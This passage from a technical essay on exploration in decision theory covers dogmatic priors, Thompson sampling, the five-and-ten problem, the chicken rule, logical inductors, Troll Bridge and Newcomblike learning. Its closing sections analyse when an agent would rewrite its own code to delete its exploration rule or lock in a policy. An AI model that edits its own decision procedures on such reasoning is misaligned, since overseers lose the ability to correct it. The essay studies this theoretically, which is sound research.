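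According to the essay, the remaining false traps also carry a complexity penalty. A world in which one particular action triggers a disaster needs an extra physical law that applies only to that action. Under a prior that favours short programs, each extra bit needed to describe this law halves the weight of the hypothesis.

We can estimate how large a penalty on the trap hypothesis is enough for the agent to explore. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5, and an untried one is worth 0.6 if it is harmless and 0 if it is a trap. The agent should try it if the chance of a trap is below 1/6. If the trap hypothesis takes three more bits to describe than the harmless one, its odds are 1 to 8, so the chance of a trap is 1/9 and the agent tries the action. Any real physical law would take far more than three bits to describe. If the untried action were worth only 0.501 when harmless, the penalty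 would have to be nine bits, but the agent would also lose very little by refusing.

This argument assumes a language in which false traps take long programs to describe. In the construction above with ε = 0.1, the dogmatic language needs only four extra bits to run any program written in the ordinary one, so by that measure the two are close. Even in the ordinary language, a description of the dogma must include its policy, but "do nothing" is a short policy and adds little length. Leike and Hutter consider the dogmatic language unnatural, but they note that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. If we require a natural language to be close to some reference language, we still have to decide which reference to use.

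Kosoy's objection, that some hypotheses predict correctly until a critical moment, also weakens the complexity argument. Such hypotheses can be simple, so their penalty is small. If one of them and the true hypothesis have predicted 10,000 observations equally well, their relative odds haven't changed. At the critical moment, the false hypothesis may switch to predictions meant to manipulate the agent, and an agent that acts on them may do something it can't undo.

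In another of Kosoy's examples, refusing to experiment also leads to an irreversible loss. Suppose the only way to escape the heat death of the universe is a controlled collapse of the vacuum, and the experiments needed to control it could trigger an uncontrolled one. An agent may lose everything at once if it runs the experiments, but it will eventually lose everything if it never does.

The essay is more persuasive about ordinary false traps, such as a belief that an unfamiliar command will destroy the computer, because an agent can read the manual or test the command on a copy. Kosoy's objection concerns the rare hypotheses that an agent can't check in such ways. The disagreement depends on how much weight a realistic prior would give these hypotheses, which neither the essay nor Kosoy estimates.

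### Thompson sampling keeps testing

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests that Thompson sampling can alleviate the problem of dogmatic priors. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved the main result behind this in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). Their agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it until nearly all of the discounted future has passed, and then draws again. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each draw lasts 44 steps if we ignore the last 1% of the discounted future.

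The only assumption is that the true environment is on the agent's countable list of hypotheses. The expected difference between the best possible value and the agent's own then shrinks to zero. Observations never drive the weight of the true environment to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. If a false hypothesis predicts something better, the agent will eventually draw that one too, test the prediction and find that it is false.

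In a simple version of the dogma, staying in the room is worth 0.2, and the agent assigns a probability of 10/11 to hell outside and 1/11 to a reward of 1 forever. A Bayes-optimal agent values leaving at about 0.09, so it stays. A Thompson sampling agent draws the optimistic hypothesis once in every 11 draws on average, and then it leaves.

| | Bayes-optimal agent | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
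| The outside is safe | 0.2 forever | 1 forever, after about 440 steps of waiting |
| The outside is hell | 0.2 forever | 0 forever, after about 440 steps of waiting |

Thompson sampling may draw a hypothesis in which a suspected trap is harmless. The agent then acts on that hypothesis, so it will discover that a false trap is harmless but will also fall into a real one. The agent expects to lose by taking this risk, so Thompson sampling protects it only if its beliefs are badly wrong.

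The guarantee also allows the agent to keep making mistakes, as long as their probability shrinks to zero. In the example where an action may start to give reward at an unknown step, Thompson sampling would not stop trying the action after it failed at step 100. Its chance of trying again would approach 1/103 per draw, so it would eventually discover the reward if it began at step 150. If the action never gives reward, the agent will still try it infinitely often, and may lose up to 44 steps of reward each time. Leike and colleagues use a similar environment to prove that their agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. They leave open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal, although Cohen and colleagues describe it as such.

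The agent's average regret per step also provably shrinks to zero, but only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. With a constant discount factor, this condition is very strict because the agent's horizon never grows, so recovery has to become faster and faster.

Even without traps, continued testing can be wasteful. In another of their examples, one option always gives slightly less than 1, exactly one of n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Suppose n is 100 and the safe option gives 0.99. The Bayes-optimal agent is right to take the safe option every time, even though it never finds the best one. Over 100 rounds, it loses 1 point compared with an agent that knows the best option. Thompson sampling, if it draws a new hypothesis each round, tries about half of the others before finding the best one and loses about 50 points.

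Kosoy gives a practical reason to use Thompson sampling anyway. For a finite list of small environments, a computer can run it in a reasonable time, whereas finding the Bayes-optimal policy is probably intractable.

The guarantee extends to several agents that learn about one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) studies players who don't know the rules of the game or, at first, that other players exist. Each player's list of hypotheses must include the strategies the others use, which is difficult because those strategies depend on beliefs about everyone else. The paper solves this with a *reflective oracle*, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The oracle sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions.

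They prove that if all players use Thompson sampling, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each player is within that margin of its best response approaches 1. Play therefore approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They prove convergence for Bayes-optimal players only when the players know the game and play it repeatedly. In an unknown game, Bayes-optimal players may stop exploring too soon.

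A best response is again measured from the player's current position, so once an agent has provoked grim trigger, defecting forever is a best response. The theorem rules out the agent remaining permanently ignorant of how to do better from that position, but it does not rule out losses on the way there.

### Telling a justified stop from lock-in

An agent that stops exploring without weighing the value of information has no good reason to stop. The greedy agent, for example, kept choosing the worst of three options because it never considered what it could learn from the other two. But the seller and the agent with the dogmatic prior both weigh that value correctly, given their beliefs, so this criterion does not distinguish between them.

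The seller and the dogmatic agent would respond differently to news. Suppose the seller, whose belief in the dollar price has fallen to 20%, hears that a similar customer paid a dollar in another shop. The belief rises to 50%, well above the 28% at which another trial becomes worthwhile, so the seller tries the dollar price again. If the dogmatic agent heard that someone else had left the room and prospered, its belief in hell would not change, because the report is equally likely under both of its hypotheses.

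Whether such news arrives depends on the world as well as on the agent. If the seller learns about demand only from its own sales, its mistake lasts as long as the dogmatic agent's. An agent can therefore be justified in stopping exploration and still be wrong forever. Lock-in is worse because a locked-in agent would stay wrong even if good evidence reached it.

Self-modification can turn a justified stop into lock-in. The seller's program could rewrite itself to charge 60 cents forever, regardless of any news. It would behave as before until the news arrived. Under the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, a perfectly optimal agent would not make this change if it assigned any probability to news that would make it switch. But the expected loss from the change can be tiny. If the program's only chance of hearing about the other shop's customer is 1% on the next step, keeping the ability to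 respond is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × $0.49, or less than half a cent. A program that saved half a cent by running simpler code would therefore make the change.

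## Exploration as a way to reason about actions not taken

Besides helping an agent learn about the world outside it, exploration can help an agent that can predict its own choices reason about actions it won't take. To compare its options, an agent must work out what would happen if it took each of them. But if it already knows which one it will take, it also knows that it won't take the others, and neither logic nor probability gives reliable answers about events that are certain not to happen. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if an agent took an action it does not take. Exploration keeps every action possible, which gives the agent a basis for such claims.

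### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent wants as much money as possible and knows the complete source code of itself and its environment. If it reasons with probabilities, it values the $10 by what it expects to happen given that it takes the $10. The probability of a result B given an action A is P(A and B)/P(A). If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, this fraction is 0/0 for every possible result of taking the $10.

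An agent that reasons with proofs can make the wrong choice with complete confidence. In one example, the agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though such a proof seems impossible because the $10 bill is worth more.

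This happens because of two facts about logic. First, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Second, by Löb's theorem (1955), a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that S is provable. A long enough search will find the proof.
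2. According to S, the $5 brings more than the $10, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its condition is false.
5. A proof of S would therefore make S true. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

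Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Its conclusion is true only because the agent acts on it. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because the proof contains no mistake to find.

The example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. Suppose instead that the agent looks for any proof of how much it would get from each bill, starting with the shortest, and takes the bill with the higher proven value. It will take the $10, because the proof that each bill yields its face value is short. But if the environment is harder to predict, the correct proofs get longer while the spurious ones barely do, so the agent finds a spurious one first.

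Giving the agent some doubt about itself doesn't reliably help either. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can still find the spurious proof when reasoning within that 95%. Doubt can also give the agent absurd expectations. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects to do badly if damaged, so it concludes that going right would be bad and keeps going left for that reason alone.

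### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy, and Slepnev (2011) built it into a proof-searching agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, tells an agent to follow the policy it would have committed to in advance.) The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once. Logicians call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the *chicken rule*.

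The agent never has to act on this rule if its formal system proves only true statements. A proof that the agent would not take the $10 would make it take the $10, so the system would have proved something false, and the rule therefore ensures that no such proof exists. The rule also blocks the spurious argument, because a proof that the agent takes the $5 would also show that it does not take the $10, which would trigger the rule.

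*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that certain agents need something like this rule. These agents can tell whether any given statement is provable. For each action, they go through the possible outcomes in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove would follow. Spurious proofs arise when an agent knows this order. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only orders that guarantee the best choice, whatever the actions' real outcomes, are those that check the best possible outcome first for every action. If an agent that uses such an order could prove that it would not take an action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best possible outcome, which would give it a reason to take that action.

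Benson-Tilsen nevertheless finds the strategy unappealing because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. Benson-Tilsen also leaves open whether an agent would delete the rule. The strategy is also hard to extend to probabilities, because an agent that must take any action it assigns probability 0 may assign that action an infinitesimal probability instead.

Giving an action a tiny probability avoids dividing by zero, but the agent's estimate of the action's consequences can still be inaccurate. *Musings on Exploration* points out that when an agent estimates what will happen given an event of probability p, its errors grow by a factor of 1/p. If its probabilities are off by 0.001 and it takes an action only 1% of the time, its estimate of what will happen after that action can be off by 0.1. The agent needs to take each action often enough to correct such errors.

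### A wealthy trader that never loses its bet

No real agent can check every possible proof, but it can use a logical inductor to estimate which statements are true. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed the logical inductor as a market in which programs called traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The prices are set so that no trader with reasonable computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent can use these prices to calculate its expected reward given each action, then choose the action for which it is highest.

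Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes how this agent could keep taking the $5. Suppose that one trader holds most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. No other trader is rich enough to shift the price, so the agent expects nothing from the $10 and takes the $5. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, so the market cancels it, and the trader can make it again in the next round with its wealth intact. The market's guarantee does not prevent this, because the trader makes no profit from the bet.

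With ε-exploration, the trader sometimes has to pay. Suppose it has $1,000, must risk $10 in each round to outweigh the other traders, and the agent takes the $10 at random in 1% of rounds. The trader then loses $10 every hundred rounds on average and runs out of money after about 10,000 rounds. From then on, the agent takes the $10 except when it explores.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, Demski and Garrabrant explain, it might treat the other rounds as a separate case to which the results of exploration do not apply. An agent with a logical inductor can generate the necessary randomness itself. Whenever the inductor's market gives an action a probability below ε, the agent takes that action. If the market learned to predict this at particular times, the probability would rise above ε and the rule would no longer make the agent take the action. The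 agent therefore takes the action about as often as ε requires, at times the market cannot predict. The rule closely resembles the chicken rule, except that the agent actually takes the unlikely actions.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) finds a gap in the argument about the wealthy trader. In the standard construction, the market limits each trader's bets according to what it could still lose. Once someone has proved that taking the $10 pays $10, a small trader can bet any amount on this without risk and so overwhelm the wealthy one. The essay concludes that Garrabrant's proof fails for the simple five-and-ten problem, and suggests that the agent could take either bill, depending on the order in which proofs appear. But this objection applies only if such a proof exists. One commenter on Garrabrant's essay explains that the five-and-ten problem stands in for harder cases, in which an agent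 cannot prove the results of its actions and has to generalise from experience. The wealthy trader remains a threat in those cases.

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that a very large agent could leave some of this exploring to simulated smaller versions of itself and learn from them, even if it faces the decision only once. Alex Appel, who wrote the essay, replies that this would speed up learning but would not make the agent explore less, since the standard design explores infinitely often anyway.

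### Exploring ever more rarely

If each action affects only its own round, the agent can reduce its losses by exploring less and less. But if its exploration rate falls too fast, the wealthy trader can keep betting against a good action forever. At a rate of 1/2^n in round n, for example, the agent explores only once on average over its whole lifetime, so the trader needs only enough money to cover a few losses.

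If the agent explores with probability 1/n in round n, it explores infinitely often, so a trader that bets in every round eventually goes broke. But a trader that bets only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on expects to lose only one bet, and it can keep the agent away from the better action in all of those rounds.

A more careful form of density-zero exploration closes this loophole. The designers list every set of rounds that an efficient program could pick out, such as all rounds, the even rounds or the powers of two. They give each set X a positive weight p(X), with all the weights adding up to 1. The agent then explores in round n with probability

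Σ_X p(X)/k_X(n),

where k_X(n) is the position of round n in the set X, and the sum covers only the sets that contain n. For example, round 1,024 is the tenth power of two if we start from 2. If that set has a weight of 1/4, it alone contributes 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%, whereas the simple 1/n rule would give less than 0.1%.

In any set X, the exploration rates add up to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, even though the overall rate falls to zero. A trader therefore can't keep betting against a good action on any set of rounds it can identify, because it would lose without limit. The agent may still miss some very rare opportunities, but no efficient trader can identify those rounds in advance.

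*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) covers the case where the market learns only much later whether the agent explored. The obvious proof that exploration happens infinitely often uses a trader who bets that the agent won't explore and would grow rich if the agent stopped exploring. If results arrive too slowly, the trader's possible debts could grow without limit while it waits. A later update to the essay resolves the problem by assuming the results always arrive within some known delay. The whole scheme also assumes that a bad action does harm in only one round.

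### Troll Bridge

All of these methods treat a random trial of an action as evidence of what would happen if the agent chose it deliberately. Troll Bridge is a problem designed so that the random trial and the deliberate choice have different results. In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, an agent can stay on its side of a bridge for a reward of 0.5 or cross for a reward of 1. But if the agent crosses because its exploration step is active, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0.

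Suppose the agent faces a new bridge each round, initially expects 0.4 from crossing, and explores in 10% of rounds by choosing at random. It prefers to stay, so it crosses only when exploring and always gets 0. Its estimate for crossing falls, and it never crosses deliberately, even though that would earn 1 every time. It averages 0.475 per round. With an initial estimate of 0.6, it would have crossed deliberately, learned that crossing usually works, and averaged 0.925.

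*Troll Bridge*, an essay that credits its results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, describes this as a minor problem for an ordinary learning algorithm, because a high enough initial estimate solves it. An agent that also reasons logically about itself can fail regardless of its initial beliefs. Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses in this round, it gets 0", and suppose the agent accepts whatever it can prove.

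1. Suppose that T is provable. The agent then expects 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying, so it will not cross deliberately.
2. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0.
3. A proof of T would therefore make T true, so by Löb's theorem T is provable.

This outline assumes that the agent's logic is consistent. In the full version, the troll also destroys the bridge if the logic is inconsistent, so the proof does not need that assumption. Once the agent finds the proof, it stops crossing. According to the essay, an agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, apparently learn that the bridge is safe, and then discover the proof and never cross deliberately again. In a related version, the agent refuses even if a successful crossing earns 10 points and an explosion loses only a millionth of a point. It is certain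 that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it does not weigh the risk.

The essay describes this as a catch-22. An agent without the chicken rule or random exploration can accept the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, but adding them gives the agent a second reason for crossing that the troll can punish, which makes a new circular proof possible.

*Passing Troll Bridge* proposes a solution in which the wealthy trader spends whatever it takes to keep the expected reward for crossing just above 0.5, so that the agent crosses deliberately. Most crossings succeed, so the trader makes money on average and its opponents lose money. The design also limits how many shares each trader can move, so that a sudden proof cannot overwhelm the wealthy trader. The result depends on an unproved conjecture about gambling. The essay calls the design a hack and says a proper solution should work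 without exploration steps.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) rejects a different step in the argument. It treats counterfactuals as subjective beliefs that only have to satisfy a few consistency rules. An agent could then prove that crossing implies a bad result without concluding that it should not cross, because the proof would not determine what the agent expects to happen if it crosses.

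### Is the problem unfair?

Appel argues in *Musings on Exploration* that Troll Bridge is a bad argument against exploration steps, since a similar troll could defeat almost any way of exploring. Some algorithms explore by overestimating the value of actions they have rarely tried, and a troll could destroy the bridge whenever the overestimation is active. If an agent explores for the value of information, the troll could strike whenever that value exceeds some threshold. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll attacked anyone thinking "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens".

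Appel compares exploration to a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign a treatment by chance so that they can attribute a difference in results to the treatment. If the environment responds to the random assignment itself, researchers cannot learn from the trial what the treatment does. Appel concludes that no agent should have to perform optimally in an environment that undermines its ability to learn about cause and effect.

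Thompson sampling was the only method that seemed to Appel to give a troll nothing to target. A commenter replied that its random draws make it vulnerable too. Appel answered that the troll needs the agent to have two distinct reasons for crossing, and Thompson sampling has no separate exploration clause. But Appel conceded that a troll could destroy the bridge whenever the agent crosses without ranking crossing highest.

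An example supports the commenter. Suppose an agent assigns a 30% probability to the hypothesis that crossing always gives a reward of 1, and otherwise expects a reward of 0. Its expected reward for crossing is then 0.3, less than the 0.5 for staying. Thompson sampling still makes the agent cross 30% of the time, but because the agent ranks staying higher, the modified troll destroys the bridge when it crosses, and the agent abandons the correct hypothesis. If the agent had started at 60%, it would have ranked crossing highest and learned that crossing is safe. The outcome of Thompson sampling therefore depends on the agent's initial beliefs here, as it does with ε-exploration.

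The defence is convincing for agents that learn only from results. *Troll Bridge* grants that there is nothing wrong with avoiding an action that has turned out badly every time. It objects mainly to an agent that has crossed safely many times and then lets a circular argument override this experience. Calling the environment unfair does not explain why that agent should be so certain.

### When others know the agent's habits

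Trolls are an artificial case, but people often respond to what they expect an agent to do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. A rare, random theft may pay off, because the interviewer cannot predict it or may excuse it as an anomaly. But if the agent concludes that it should steal regularly, the interviewer will see that it is untrustworthy and refuse to hire it.

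In Garrabrant's version with the two bills, the agent receives the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward for being predicted to take the $5. Suppose this reward is $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent takes the $5, and the agent explores the other bill in 1% of rounds. The predictor knows the agent's habits but not when it will explore.

| Bill the agent usually takes | Predicted chance of the $5 | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
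|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 99% | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | 1% | $6 | $11 |

The agent finds by exploring that taking the $10 brings $5 more, whatever its habit. It therefore learns to take the $10 and usually gets $11, although with the opposite habit it would usually get $104. Its experiments correctly measure the effect of one unexpected choice, but not the effect of changing its habit. This is a form of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards people whom it expects to turn down a smaller, certain gain.

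The result changes if the predictor also knows when the agent will explore. Then the agent always gets $105 for taking the $5 and $10 for taking the $10, so it learns the right answer from random trials. Exploration misleads the agent only if the predictor responds to the agent's general habits and not to the particular trial.

Exploration can also destroy cooperation. In Garrabrant's example, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict its move and copy it. At first both cooperate and get 3 points each. When the agent explores by defecting at random, the opponent fails to predict it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 5. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to predict this and defects too, and both then get 1.

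*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that common learning algorithms have this problem too. Its example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and the trial may well favour careful driving. But if a whole fleet always drives carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of the cars, which then take longer to arrive and lose some of the safety benefit. People have reportedly bullied timid self-driving cars in this way.

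Bell and colleagues study algorithms, including Q-learning and Sarsa, that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes is one of the best available when others expect the agent to follow that policy. In the table, always taking the $10 is ratifiable, but usually taking the $5 is not, because the $10 would bring $5 more. They prove that if such an algorithm settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the best policy earns 10 per round, but the only ratifiable one earns 5.

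Exploration rules out the better policy. An agent that stops exploring may never get accurate estimates for the actions it doesn't take. The theorem then requires only that all the actions it takes be equally good, which is true of any policy that always takes the same action. An agent that started with the $5 and never tried the $10 could therefore keep getting $105 per round.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In *Death in Damascus*, another puzzle from philosophy, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he expects the traveller to go. If escaping is worth 10 and dying 0, the traveller does best to choose each city half the time, for an average of 5, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. But ε-exploration always favours one action, so an agent that uses it never settles on equal chances, and keeps changing its preferred city as Death comes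 to expect each new choice.

Bell and colleagues had more success with an algorithm that chooses each action with a probability that depends on the action's estimated value, and that becomes less random over time. They tested it on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy in this variant is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the algorithm reliably learned it if its randomness fell slowly enough. They also constructed a three-action problem in which even this algorithm almost surely never settles on a policy.

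### Exploring predictably

*Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers making the agent's trials predictable, which could help if the problem is that nobody expects them. If the predictor in the example above knew in advance that the agent would try the $5 in a certain round, the agent would get $105 and learn that taking the $5 predictably is a good idea.

This creates two new difficulties. If the agent's own logical inductor can also predict the trials, the agent again knows which action it will take and has no reliable estimates for the others, as in the five-and-ten problem. Opponents can also exploit predictable trials. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who knows that the agent is about to cooperate can defect, so the agent may learn never to cooperate.

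To address the second difficulty, the essay suggests exploring policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. An opponent that recognises this policy gets about 1 point per round by always defecting and about 3 by always cooperating, so it should cooperate. The agent then learns that NicerBot works well and can adopt it. But a shrewd opponent might hold out for a more generous policy, and agents that learn from ordinary exploration would still defect.

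The essay addresses the first difficulty by having the agent decide in two stages. The agent runs its logical inductor for a short time and uses the result to choose a policy, then runs the inductor for longer and applies that policy. The agent explores when it chooses the policy. This exploration is random from the early stage's point of view, but other players who compute for longer can predict it. The essay describes this approach as somewhat unprincipled, because the early stage chooses the policy and may not yet have sensible beliefs.

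### Exploration that never happens

A perfect predictor can prevent an agent from ever trying an action. In the puzzle Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds an agent stranded in the desert and offers it a ride to town only if the driver predicts that the agent will pay on arrival. Suppose the situation repeats, the ride costs $100, and being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000. The agent normally pays, but decides to explore by refusing to pay the next time it is in town.

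The driver foresees the refusal and leaves the agent in the desert. The agent can't carry out its plan without reaching town, so the plan still applies in the next round. The agent loses $1,000 in every round while it waits to perform an experiment that would have saved it $100. Decision theorists call this *stuck exploration*.

The agent can avoid getting stuck by tying its plan to a particular round instead of to its next visit to town. It then loses $1,000 in that round and goes back to paying in the next. But it still learns nothing about refusing to pay in town, because it is never in town when it would refuse. To learn about refusing, it would have to realise that the driver is predicting its behaviour.

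The exploration rule for logical inductors can also get an agent stuck. The agent reaches town only when it will pay, so the market assigns an ever higher probability to its paying there. Once this probability exceeds the limit set by ε, the rule makes the agent refuse. The driver foresees this too and leaves the agent in the desert, where it gathers no new evidence about what it does in town.

### Testing without random trials

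*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a theory of learning that does not require random trials or define the rewards of actions the agent doesn't take. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must test it by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of what was promised.

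One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even a hypothesis that has lost all its wealth can eventually bid again. As with density-zero exploration, the agent never stops testing, but on average it loses less and less reward to the tests.

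Suppose this agent faces the two bills and a predictor that foresees each of its choices. One hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises $110. When this hypothesis wins the auction, the predictor expects the agent to take the $10, so the agent gets only $10 and the hypothesis loses $100. Another hypothesis recommends the $5 and promises $105, which the agent always receives when it follows that recommendation, so the agent learns to take the $5. The agent tests hypotheses through ordinary choices made by its usual procedure, so a predictor that can foresee its choices can also foresee its tests.

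This is an instance of a general theorem. If some option reliably yields at least a certain reward, and both the option and that bound are easy to compute, the agent will eventually earn at least that much on average. The theorem does not help against a predictor that knows only the agent's habits, because taking the $5 then no longer guarantees $105. The theory also measures each choice only by the reward in the same round, so it does not account for traps.

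Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that randomising would solve some of the same problems, but they find it implausible that rationality requires it. They point out that an agent randomising to minimise its regret can end up minimising its actual reward.

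## Whether an agent would keep its own exploration rule

An exploration rule lowers an agent's reward whenever it leads to a worse action, but the agent may need the rule to compare its actions at all. An agent that can edit its own code has to weigh the lost reward against the ability to compare actions. Decision theorists disagree about whether it would keep the rule, and their theorems so far cover only some kinds of agents and changes.

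### Approving a rule and insisting on it

*Seeking Collaborators* describes the general problem as working out when one agent (the predecessor) would deliberately modify another (its successor). The two are usually the same agent at different times.

A feature is *reflectively consistent* if an agent that has it would approve a successor that has it too. Reflective stability is stricter, because the agent must approve only successors that have the feature. Arbital's satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it would approve either another satisficer or an agent that always seeks the best result.

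The agent that stood to gain 0.2 by deleting its exploration step would not approve a successor that kept the step, so its exploration is not even reflectively consistent. An agent that expects the same reward with or without the step would have no reason to delete it, but might drop it while tidying its code. Only an agent that expects to lose reward by deleting the step will reliably protect it.

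### Appel's argument and Demski's reply

*Musings on Exploration* predicts that exploration steps will "probably be self-modified away", and Appel gives two reasons. The first is that exploration can lead into traps, and an agent that understands them will want to stop taking that risk. The second is that an exploration step makes the decision rule inconsistent, because the agent maximises expected utility except when the step overrides it.

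Appel's example is AIXI, the idealised Bayes-optimal agent. At any given time, AIXI expects more utility from its own policy than from the same policy with random exploration added, because a Bayes-optimal agent already makes every trial it considers worthwhile.

Demski replied in a comment that an agent would keep exploring if it could recognise that exploration was useful. His main example was the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action that it can prove it will not take. It is unclear how a proof-searching agent could decide anything without this rule, and the agent could see that deleting it would destroy its ability to reason about the alternatives. Appel's first reason also has little force here, because the rule protects the agent's reasoning without needing to be triggered.

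Demski compares the choice to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in the other only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. An agent that sees the million would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, but an agent disposed to do that finds the second box empty. The chicken rule has the same structure. If an agent found a proof that it would not take the $10 bill, the proof alone would give it no ordinary reason to take the bill. But being ready to take the bill in response to such a proof keeps the agent's reasoning reliable when it finds none. An agent might delete the rule if it judges the rule only when it fires, but keep it if it judges its whole policy in advance.

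The two arguments concern different agents. AIXI's beliefs assign an expected value to every action, including those it never takes, so by its own standards it loses nothing by deleting a random exploration step. Demski's agent may have no reliable expected values to compare without the chicken rule. Demski also finds it somewhat plausible that an agent could generally rely on the chicken rule but decide not to use it in cases like Troll Bridge. The agent's reasoning for setting the rule aside would then depend partly on the rule itself.

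### Can the chicken rule justify itself?

Benson-Tilsen left open in 2014 whether the chicken rule is reflectively consistent, but one of his theorems shows what an agent could lose by deleting it. In his model, an agent's choice can be predicted from each option's true outcome and the outcome the agent first tries to prove for that option. Suppose an agent without the chicken rule faces the $5 and $10 bills, and first tries to prove that taking the $5 brings $5 and that taking the $10 brings nothing. By the theorem, it takes the $5. If it instead starts with the highest possible outcome for both bills, which has the same effect as the chicken rule, it takes the $10, so deleting the rule would cost it $5.

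An agent that relies on proofs may be unable to see this. Suppose it considers a successor that has the chicken rule and uses the same formal system. Because of the rule, a system that proves only true statements cannot prove which bill this successor will take. The agent can prove only that the successor will get at least $5, since either bill pays that much. It can also prove that a successor without the rule will get exactly $5. If the agent compares the two by guaranteed reward, they tie, and it has no reason to delete the rule or insist on it, even though the successor with the rule would actually get $10.

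An agent could break the tie by using probabilities. If it were 99% sure that its formal system is sound, it would expect at least 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5 = $9.95 from the successor with the rule, and would keep the rule.

Demski expects that switching to probabilities may change the problem in other ways, because Löb's theorem no longer applies. The proof of that theorem uses the fact that if A and "if A, then B" are both provable, so is B. This step fails when "provable" is replaced with "at least 95% likely", because A and "if A, then B" can each have a probability of 95% while B has only 90%. Löb's theorem has shaped most of what theorists know about tiling in pure logic, so Demski cautions that the answer for random exploration could be very different from the one for the chicken rule, even though the two now seem closely analogous.

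### An estimate that depends on exploration

Demski's reply requires the agent to recognise that exploration is useful. An agent that learns from experience gets the evidence for this by exploring.

Suppose an agent works through a long series of tasks. Exploring lowers its score by 1 point per task, but finding a better method adds 30 points on that task. Exploration is worthwhile if it succeeds on more than one task in 30. If the true success rate is 5%, exploration gains 1.5 points per task on average, which is more than the 1 point it loses. After 50 tasks, 28% of these agents will have found a better method at most once. If they judge by this record, they will estimate a success rate of 2% or less and a gain of at most 0.6 points per task, and they will delete their exploration rule.

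The other 72% keep exploring and can review the question later with more evidence, so an agent that wrongly keeps its exploration rule will tend to discover the mistake. An agent that wrongly deletes the rule stops collecting the evidence that could have revealed its mistake. If the agents review the question repeatedly, the share that has deleted exploration can only rise. A more careful agent would consider the value of further evidence before deleting the rule, which makes the mistake rarer but does not rule it out.

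This supports Appel's prediction about what agents will do, but it also means that an agent's decision to delete its exploration step is poor evidence that the step was useless. In an agent built on a logical inductor, a wealthy trader could also distort the estimate by betting that keeping the step leads to ruin, because deleting the step would cancel the bet.

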